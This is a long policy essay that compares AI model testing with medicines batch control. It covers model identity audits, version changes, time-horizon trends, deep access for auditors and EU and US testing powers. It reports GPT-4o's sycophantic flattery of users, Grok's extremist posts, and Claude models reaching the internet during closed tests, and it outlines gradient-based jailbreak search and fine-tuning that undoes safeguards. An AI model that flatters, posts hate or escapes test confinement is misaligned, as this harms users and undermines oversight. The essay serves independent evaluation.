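In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared hosted versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models with the weights Meta had published. They sent the same 20 to 25 prompts to both, collected about ten answers per prompt and measured how many characters matched, position by position. If the host's answers differed from those produced by Meta's weights more than the latter differed from one another, the host was probably running something else. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Of the 31 endpoints tested, each one company's offering of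 one model, 11 deviated from Meta's weights.

Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosting companies. All of its endpoints passed, but so did those of several competitors.

The Llama models in that study are now old, but the problem has persisted. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't sell. They found 17 such services in the methods of 187 research papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Answers from the shadow APIs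 sometimes scored lower for harmfulness than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety test through such a service could make the official model look either safer or more harmful than it is.

Identity tests have become very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, 50 times for each of five prompts. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices acts as a fingerprint. The researchers tested all 240 combinations in which one of 16 recent models posed as another, and detected the switch with high reliability. An audit cost less than five cents for the four models they priced.

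The harder task is to avoid accusing honest companies. Hosts can legitimately change settings or add instructions, and Miao and colleagues found that changed settings alone could make a genuine model fail. *AgentProv* (2026) reports the same problem with hidden instructions and compares the model's choice of tools instead of its wording. This method detected every substitution among 630 pairs of models, but it works only for assistants that use tools.

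Tests that tolerate legitimate variation may miss a host that cheats only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that Gao and colleagues' method did no better than chance when a host sent a fifth of requests to a quantised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write under any normal settings, which should help detect such mixtures. A host that recognised the audit could still answer it with the genuine model.

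These methods could help a public laboratory restore part of the chain of custody. The laboratory could record a model's fingerprint while evaluating it before release, then buy access to the public version like any other customer and compare the two, much as inspectors visit pharmacies. A mismatch would not prove misconduct, since the developer might have added a filter, but it would give the laboratory a reason to ask. A match would be weaker evidence than a matching hash, because a small change that affects only rare requests might well leave the model's answers about its favourite colours unchanged. Extra training on one subject does tend to leave traces elsewhere, however, and Gao and colleagues could often detect training on computer code from a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

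Stronger proof requires the host's cooperation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area and issue a signed statement of exactly which code and weights they have loaded. Of the available methods, this is the closest to a tamper-evident seal. Cai and colleagues tried it with a small Llama model, and it reduced the system's overall speed by less than 3% at 64 simultaneous requests. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host, and needs a published hash to compare with the statement.

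### Keeping a portion for a second opinion

If a laboratory reports that a model helps people make weapons, the developer will want a second opinion. A laboratory that has the weights can keep an exact copy as a retention sample. Unlike a food sample, the copy won't spoil, and any number of experts can test it without using it up.

With API access alone, the laboratory can keep only its inputs, the outputs and a record of the settings. These would allow the document review that Article 35 grants to food businesses. The review could be unusually thorough, because a second expert could reread every answer and decide whether the first laboratory was right to call it dangerous. But the expert couldn't ask the model anything new once the developer had altered or withdrawn it, which could happen soon. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more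 than four months that found 37 suspected changes.

Developers could solve this by keeping a frozen copy of the whole tested system and giving the laboratory its hash. The copy would have to include the software, instructions and filters as well as the weights. Live tools are harder to freeze. The railway's booking records change every minute, so the evaluator would need to replace them with a fixed set of invented bookings.

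It may be worth leaving the retained copy with the company, even though that sounds like a poor safeguard, because every laboratory that stores the weights is another place from which someone could steal them. Medicines inspectors face a similar difficulty with sterile products, which they might contaminate by taking a sample. The WHO guidelines suggest that the factory's own staff take the sample while the inspector watches through a window. An AI developer's staff could likewise load the frozen copy while an inspector checked the hash, and a second laboratory could then run its own tests on it.

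The two laboratories would have to compare failure rates, because they should not expect identical answers. When Cai and colleagues ran two small open-weight models with the randomness switched off, the outputs never exactly matched those from commercial hosts. If one laboratory found 12 failures in 30,000 random conversations and the other found 15, their results would agree as closely as anyone could expect.

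## Whether a test result still applies after the model changes

Every pack of medicine carries a batch number and an expiry date, so a pharmacist can tell which test results apply to the pack and for how long. For factories that run continuously, the text that the Council of the EU negotiated for the new medicines directive counts everything made in a given period as one batch. When a laboratory finds a fault, the batch number identifies the packs that share it, and the rest can stay on sale.

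The expiry date comes from stability studies, in which the company stores packs at a set temperature and humidity and tests them every few months. Suppose a tablet must contain at least 95% of the labelled amount of drug when it leaves the factory and at least 90% while it is on sale. If it loses up to 2 percentage points a year, a tablet that starts at 95% takes at least two and a half years to fall to 90%. The company might then claim a shelf life of two years.

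An AI model's weights don't decay, but people keep changing the system around them, and sometimes the weights too. The developer may retrain the model behind the railway's assistant, the railway may rewrite the assistant's instructions, and whoever runs the servers may update the software. European regulators have an elaborate system for handling changes to medicines.

### How regulators handle changes to a medicine

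A change to an authorised medicine is called a variation. It can be as small as a new company address or as large as a new disease to treat. MedPath's *European Commission Publishes New Variations Guidelines to Streamline Drug Lifecycle Management* describes how the EU sorts variations by risk:

- Type IA variations have minimal impact. The company can make the change first and report it within a year.
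- Type IB variations are also minor, but the company has to notify the authority and wait 30 days in case it objects.
- Type II variations are major, and the company needs approval before it makes them.

The EU has recently overhauled these rules, partly because companies are submitting more variations, as EMA's *New variations guidelines news* explains. An amended regulation has applied since January 2025 and new guidelines since January 2026, according to EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*.

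A company can also seek approval in advance for a plan that describes a change and the tests it will run. If the regulator approves the plan and the tests later come out as agreed, the change itself needs less scrutiny. Freyr, a consultancy that helps companies with such applications, expects the new guidelines to increase the use of these plans. In an emergency, a company that discovers a new danger can restrict the use of its medicine without waiting for approval, and the restriction stands unless the authority objects within 24 hours.

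Influenza viruses mutate, so the World Health Organization recommends vaccine strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere. The manufacturer replaces the strains, keeps the rest of its process and applies for a fast approval without repeating the large clinical trials. Laboratories still check every batch, but they need new reference materials because the usual potency test works only with materials matched to the strain.

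The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI, such as the program that looks for tumours in chest scans. Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. With its application, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer could, for example, retrain the program on images from a new brand of scanner and release the new version without another application, provided it passes the agreed tests. Changing the program to look for a different disease would normally fall outside the plan and need a new application.

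Laboratory control can therefore still work when a product changes. But a change control plan relies on the company knowing which results would show that the new version is worse. A larger share of missed tumours is one such result for the chest-scan program, but nobody has a complete list of such results for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Three AI systems that changed in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main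 signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version had done well in automated tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

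OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. In the EU's terms, it treated a major variation (Type II) as a minor one (Type IA). The model's name didn't indicate the change either. By its own count, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in less than a year, all under the same name. A report that identified the model only as "GPT-4o" would not have shown which version was tested, just as a medicine's brand name does not identify the batch.

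A change control plan might well have allowed this update, because OpenAI would have listed the tests it already had, and the update would have passed them.

A few months later, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models:

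- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server occasionally made very unlikely words likely. A few people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
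- Also in late August, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word and removed an old workaround that they thought they no longer needed. It had been hiding a deeper fault, which sometimes made the system discard the most probable word. The fault came and went depending on such things as which operations had run just before.

Anthropic fixed most of this by mid-September. Its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The decline may also have been too small for the tests to detect. If a model normally answers half of a 600-question test correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, its expected score falls by 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone moves a score on a test of that size by about 2 points.

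The faults also affected customers unequally. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. On Anthropic's own service, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Two laboratories testing nominally the same model that week could therefore have got different results without either making a mistake.

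Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed much more visibly. In July 2025 it posted extremist messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update late on 7 July had brought back discarded instructions, and that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off. In its apology, quoted by Wccftech, xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

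That is the company's own account, and other instructions had changed at about the same time. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of the two changes, but both were changes to instructions, so the weights could have stayed the same on either explanation. A week later, xAI rewrote the system prompt of its new model, Grok 4, to stop it from looking up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

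### What 60 days means for AI

The EU's 60-day limit for batch release starts when the laboratory receives the samples, under Article 114 of the medicines directive (*Title XI Supervision and Sanctions*, 2020). The EU has adopted a new directive and regulation on medicines, published on 3 December 2026. Most of their provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), so Article 114 should govern batch release until then.

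AI moves a long way in 60 days. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months, the horizon of the best models therefore grows by a factor of

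2^(t/3.6).

This comes to roughly 1.5 for 60 days, about 10 for a year, and about 100 for the tablet's two-year shelf life.

These figures describe the best available models. A model that a laboratory received on day 1 has the same weights on day 60, so a correct result for it is still correct. But the result may matter less by then, because many people will have moved to a more capable model.

The growth rate looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons of individual models could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10%, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 over 60 days and about 8 to 13 over a year.

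The practical meaning of a factor of 1.5 is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of this anomaly lies between 2 and 30 minutes, a range the best models passed some time ago. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is messier than METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI had found in its own work. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. If Naam is right, a laboratory that takes 60 days falls less far behind in practice than the formula suggests.

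The gaps between releases don't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's time-horizon estimate was about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. If a laboratory had received Opus 4.5 on its release date and taken the full 60 days, its report would have been current for about two weeks. OpenAI moved at least as fast. METR published results for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in the 65 days from 4 February to 10 April 2026, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

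A laboratory can work faster than that. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in a day. The rest of the time is spent setting up access, choosing tools, restarting failed runs and checking whether the model cheated. Two weeks is a small part of the gap between releases, and the delay is shorter if the laboratory starts before release, as vaccine laboratories do. Even Hassabis's 30 days correspond to a factor of only about 1.2. Lack of staff is a bigger constraint than lack of time. After METR's update in May 2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published time horizon.

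Preparation is a bigger problem than the 60 days. Vaccine companies give a laboratory a year's notice, which is worthwhile because the laboratory can then use their methods on thousands of batches that are all supposed to be alike. Since each new AI model is supposed to improve on the last, a year's preparation for one particular model would be useless. A public laboratory therefore needs methods that are ready before it knows what the next model can do.

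### Better tools for the same weights

Even if a developer changes nothing, users may learn to get better results from a model. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the arithmetic problems they gave an existing OpenAI model, and its score on one set rose from about 18% to 79%. An earlier test without those words would have been accurate for the prompts it used but would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

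Current models already reason step by step, so prompting them to do so adds little, but much of what they can do depends on the software that lets them run programs, search for information and correct their mistakes. METR tries out such software on a small set of tasks for each model before the main test. Its result therefore applies to the model with a particular set of tools. If someone publishes better tools a month later, the old result becomes a lower bound on what the model can do.

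Tablets don't improve in storage, and their shelf life depends on a chemical process that the company can measure. How long an AI test result stays valid, however, depends partly on what other people will invent.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that finds a bad batch of medicine tells wholesalers and pharmacies the batch number, and they send the packs back. The company can't retrieve doses that patients have already taken, but nobody can copy those doses. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o worked better than a medicine recall because every copy in use was on servers that OpenAI controlled or whose operators it could instruct.

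The developer of an open-weight model can remove the file from its website and ask others to do the same, but copies on private computers keep working. In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

Many of the copies will also differ from the model the laboratory tested. Hobbyists routinely retrain open-weight models to stop them refusing requests, and publish the modified versions. A laboratory could identify each version separately, but it could not test them all, and criminals would not submit theirs for testing.

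Testers can try to anticipate the modifications. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did not reach the company's "High" risk level. This is the right kind of test for open weights, although it covers only the training methods and tools available at the time.

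A recall of an open-weight model could still protect ordinary users from a fault, because many people use the model through a hosting company instead of running it themselves, and an authority could order hosts in its own country to withdraw it. It would do little to stop someone who wants the model because it is dangerous. If a model has dangerous abilities, publishing its weights can't be undone, so testing for them has to come first. A laboratory that finds a danger later can only warn the likely victims.

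### Keeping results current

For models that stay on a company's servers, the simplest remedy is for the developer to number each version, keep it unchanged and tell customers which one they are using. Many developers already sell dated versions through their APIs, but people who use the developers' apps usually get the current version.

A complete freeze on changes after testing would be a mistake. If someone publishes a phrase that defeats the railway's filter, the railway should block it that day. A rule requiring a new test first would also have delayed OpenAI's repairs to GPT-4o. The EU's emergency procedure for medicines is a good precedent, since it lets a company restrict a medicine first and justify the restriction afterwards. An AI version would have to cover only changes that make a system safer, and developers would sometimes be wrong about which changes those are.

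A hash of the weights would have revealed the GPT-4o update, but not the changes to Claude or Grok. A laboratory could also ask for hashes of the instructions and the server software, but these would change with every harmless repair, and a hash can't show whether a change matters. The hashed instructions would also have to be the ones that reach the model. xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and in February 2025 users spotted a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and the company removed it (Fortune, 2025). But in July the old instructions came in through other software, so a check of the published prompt alone might have missed them.

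Developers could notify the laboratory of changes, as medicines companies do. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. Such a promise would not have helped with Claude, because Anthropic did not realise that a routine change in traffic would affect the answers. Developers also make far more changes than drug companies, so a notification system would need something like Type IA, with trivial changes listed monthly or yearly. New training, new tools or the removal of a filter should trigger a retest. So should some events outside the company, such as the publication of a new attack on models.

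Developers will misjudge some changes and overlook others, so the laboratory also has to check the public version without waiting for a notice. How often it should check depends on how long faults last. A single check at a random time in a 30-day month would have had about a 1 in 6 chance of falling within the five days or so of the GPT-4o update, and a 1 in 45 chance of falling within Grok's 16 hours. Hourly checks would have fallen within both periods, and the study that tracked 189 endpoints showed that cheap hourly checks are feasible. To have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, the laboratory would need about 375 independent conversations, preferably from separate accounts, because Anthropic's system kept sending the same users to the same servers. The laboratory would also have to recognise the fault. Thai characters in an English answer are easy to spot,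 but flattery is hard to spot unless someone has thought to test for it.

Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. Vaccine laboratories do something similar. Writing as director of the EDQM, Keitel explains in *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality* that the laboratories follow trends in their results across batches and can act before a batch fails.

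Some results should also have an expiry date. A finding that a model can't break into a company's network should expire, because someone with better tools may prove it wrong, and so should a finding that a filter withstood attack. A finding that the model can break in doesn't need an expiry date, because an unchanged version will not lose the ability. Nobody can calculate the right period from stability data, but three months would be a reasonable start, as it is close to both METR's doubling time and the gap between the two Claude models. If each retest took two weeks, a team testing one model at a time could keep results up to date for about six models.

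A laboratory must also be able to withdraw a result that was wrong from the start. EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024) includes a standard form for nullifying a certificate. AI evaluators need such a form too. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published time horizons, although none of the models had changed.

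## Who can obtain a model for testing

Medicines inspectors in the EU can take samples without a company's permission. Under Article 111 of the medicines directive, they may enter the premises of manufacturers and sellers, without notice if necessary, examine documents, and take samples for a public laboratory to test. The new medicines directive will replace this article, probably from December 2028.

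Article 15 of Regulation (EU) 2017/625 requires food businesses to give inspectors access to premises, goods and computer systems when a check requires it. Article 36 lets an authority order food online without identifying itself and use it as an official sample, so a dishonest seller can't pick out a good jar of honey for the inspector. Once the product arrives, the authority must tell the seller why it was ordered, and the seller can still ask for a second expert opinion.

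The British and American AI evaluators have no comparable right to a model and depend largely on agreements with developers. Some tests require something only the developer can provide, but others don't. People who object to the comparison with food and medicines often argue that all AI tests require it, so testing has to depend on such agreements.

### Testing as an anonymous customer

Anyone can buy API access to most leading models. A public laboratory could buy it through an account that doesn't reveal its identity, and would then be testing the same system that a criminal could pay to use. It could measure how often a model gives wrong advice, hire experts to attack the filters, and repeat the tests every month.

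Simple tests are also cheap. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices for that model starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anonymous customers can't buy Mythos 5.2, but its price gives an idea of what a top model costs. At those rates, the 30,000 conversations needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $1,440 if each used 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

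An anonymous customer learns much less about what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and as Mythos 5.2, which is only for vetted organisations and has looser safeguards for work in computer security and biology. On a test of general scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so a Fable customer could have measured almost all of the model's ability in that area. But for its cybersecurity and protein design tests, Anthropic publishes Mythos's scores instead of Fable's, because Fable's safeguards intervene in such tasks. A customer who asked Fable to break into a test network would therefore mostly be testing the safeguards.

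A public laboratory would also find it hard to stay anonymous while asking a model about nerve agents. Developers monitor for misuse, and the laboratory's questions would look much like a poisoner's. For its Mythos models, Anthropic by default keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A developer that noticed the questions might close the account. Governments could forbid developers from closing a public laboratory's account, but the laboratory would have to identify itself to benefit from the rule. Food inspectors can order honey without standing out because many other people order it.

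Customers also have to wait for the release, so a laboratory that obtains a model as a customer will learn of any dangerous capability no earlier than anyone else.

### What deep access adds

Deep access means access beyond the ordinary API, such as to the weights, the model's internal states, the source code or a version without safeguards. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early case for it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations. The paper also recommends giving auditors information about how the developer made and tested the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

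Suppose a tester is looking for an odd phrase that makes a model answer forbidden questions. Through an API, the tester tries a phrase, reads the answer and guesses what to try next. With the weights, the tester can calculate how much each possible change to the phrase would raise the probability of a forbidden answer. A program then makes the most promising change and repeats the calculation, thousands of times if necessary. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found such phrases using open-weight models, and some of them also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers didn't have. A laboratory can therefore do some of this work without the developer's help, but it can't count on a phrase found on one model working on another.

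A tester with the weights can also retrain the model. Developers sometimes train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, and a tester who could only ask questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone. In 2025 Zora Che, Casper and colleagues found that 16 steps of further training, a tiny amount, could undo the best suppression methods. They also found that attacks which alter the model give a cautious estimate of how well new prompt-based attacks will work. Such an estimate would be useful to a laboratory whose red team has found nothing, since the laboratory otherwise has little idea what a better team might find.

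*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so that they can help developers find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The two versions of Anthropic's model suggest one reason, which is that developers put stronger safeguards around the public version as models become more dangerous, so an ordinary customer can measure less of what the model can do.

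But many important tests don't require the weights. In April 2026 AISI, the British institute, published its test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A test like this needs a model that doesn't refuse, the right tools and a lot of computing time, but the evaluator only has to watch what the model does.

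To limit the risk of theft, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, or through a special interface that lets them retrain the model and read its internal states without downloading it. The developer's staff would have to set up either arrangement, so the objection is correct about deep access to models with private weights. But the developer's cooperation need not be voluntary. A vaccine company also has to supply its methods and special reagents before a laboratory can test a batch, and it does so because it can't sell the vaccine otherwise.

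### Public weights and private models

Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model. A laboratory with enough computers can retrain it, read its internal states and run it without filters, just as a chemist can run any test on a tablet. But the laboratory usually lacks the training data and the developer's own test results. A medicines authority would have the equivalent information from the company's application for approval.

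At the other extreme, models that a company uses only internally have no public API, so testers can't buy access anonymously, and outsiders may not even know that a model exists. These models can still affect people outside the company, as happened when the unreleased OpenAI model posted on GitHub. The Next Web reports that in September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

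Medicines inspectors can enter a factory even if its product isn't on the market. The EU's AI Act is weaker here because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer places a model on the market. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, add that the obligations for models should not cover purely internal use unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The Act might therefore cover a company that relies on an internal model to run a public service, but probably not one that uses the model only for research.

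### The EU's power to demand access

The Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The most relevant power here is in the European Commission's *Article 92*. After consulting a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the Office has demanded are insufficient. It may also investigate the most capable models for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers across the EU, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

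The words "in particular" suggest that the office doesn't have to wait for an alert, so it could arguably test every major new model. It can't do so secretly under Article 92, because the Commission has to send the developer a request that states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for giving access, and the fines for refusal. The office may also talk to the developer beforehand about the developer's own tests and safeguards. A food authority that buys honey online can keep its test secret until the jar arrives. To test a model unannounced, the office would have to buy API access like any other customer.

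Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". A later regulation, European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), is much more specific. Under its Article 2, the Commission can demand several kinds of access, as long as they suit the purpose of the evaluation:

- The weights. The text doesn't settle whether the developer has to hand over a copy or may let testers work with the weights on its own servers. The tester could search for attacks and retrain the model either way.
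- The infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers could check whether the software and settings match those that customers get. The faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were in this part of the system.
- The system state, which testers may inspect and modify while they interact with the model. This presumably includes the model's internal calculations, so testers could see whether changing one of them makes a refusal disappear.
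- Employee-level access, or "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Without this provision, a developer could give the Commission a limited version made for evaluators while its own staff used one without filters.

The developer must also make sure that no technical or other restriction seriously hinders an appropriate evaluation. A filter that blocked every question about hacking would surely count as such a restriction if the Commission wanted to know how a model could help a hacker. The Commission may also set minimum speeds, which matter because 30,000 conversations take almost three weeks at one a minute but only five hours at 100 a minute.

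The Commission may make a developer switch off any logging that could record the testers' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the testers' questions might train its next model to answer them well, or work out what the Commission suspects. Medicines laboratories don't need this power because a medicines company can't watch what a chemist does with a tablet. With logging off, the AI testing laboratory would have to keep its own records in case of a dispute, and would need someone with access to the servers to confirm that the logging was off.

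The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may rule out some of the most experienced people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even more limited than the AI Office's small staff.

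Under Article 101 of the Act, a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. In urgent cases, where a model seems to break the Act and could cause serious damage, the Commission may keep it off the market before formal proceedings begin.

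On paper, the EU has most of the powers a control laboratory needs to obtain a released model, and in some respects more than a food inspector has. No evaluation under Article 92 had come to light by early December 2026, but the power was only four months old, and the article doesn't require the AI Office to announce evaluations. The office can begin a compliance check only after it has asked for documents and found them insufficient. Until it uses the power against a reluctant developer, nobody will know how quickly it can obtain a model's weights or whether a court would support it.

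### The American voluntary system

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs a small group of national security officials to develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early.

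Developers can decline to have their models tested under the White House's framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use, or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials had met the order's deadline and were discussing the next steps.

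The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists article argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the assessments. Their staff already do classified work, so secrecy would not be an obstacle. The government would still make the final decisions.

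The American system still has an important advantage over the European one because it gives testers a model before even selected customers receive it. The AI Act mostly applies after a developer has put a model on the market. For dangerous abilities, earlier access may be more useful than a stronger legal power that comes too late. But this access is limited to testing for cyberattack abilities, and it depends on each developer continuing to agree.

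Developers are under some pressure to agree to "voluntary" testing. The US government relied on requests to get models for its own tests, but it had the legal power to stop others from getting them. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreigners from using them, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A company that hopes to sell its next model abroad will hesitate to refuse a request from the same government.

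### Britain and Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company's announcement that the two "are the same model", with different levels of safeguards. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release.

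Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. In public the British government was more relaxed, and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only a week earlier. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

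On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as models the institute would not get to test early, but neither company confirmed this.

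The White House wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. That aim is reasonable if a model can find unrepaired security holes. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". GPT-6 Astra had nevertheless reached the British testers before its release, so either the Americans had finished with it first or the policy had exceptions.

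*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states that the request was the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but the earlier reports don't establish this. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch and wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including international ones, so the government had some influence over who received the model. It is still unclear whether the government specifically asked Anthropic to leave out the British before 1 September.

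Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, AISI's staff could still buy it like anyone else and attack its safeguards. But they had lost the chance to test it before release, and they did not have the version that would answer their questions about hacking. TechSpot notes that Fable's safeguards block some high-risk cybersecurity work, which is the work AISI needed to measure.

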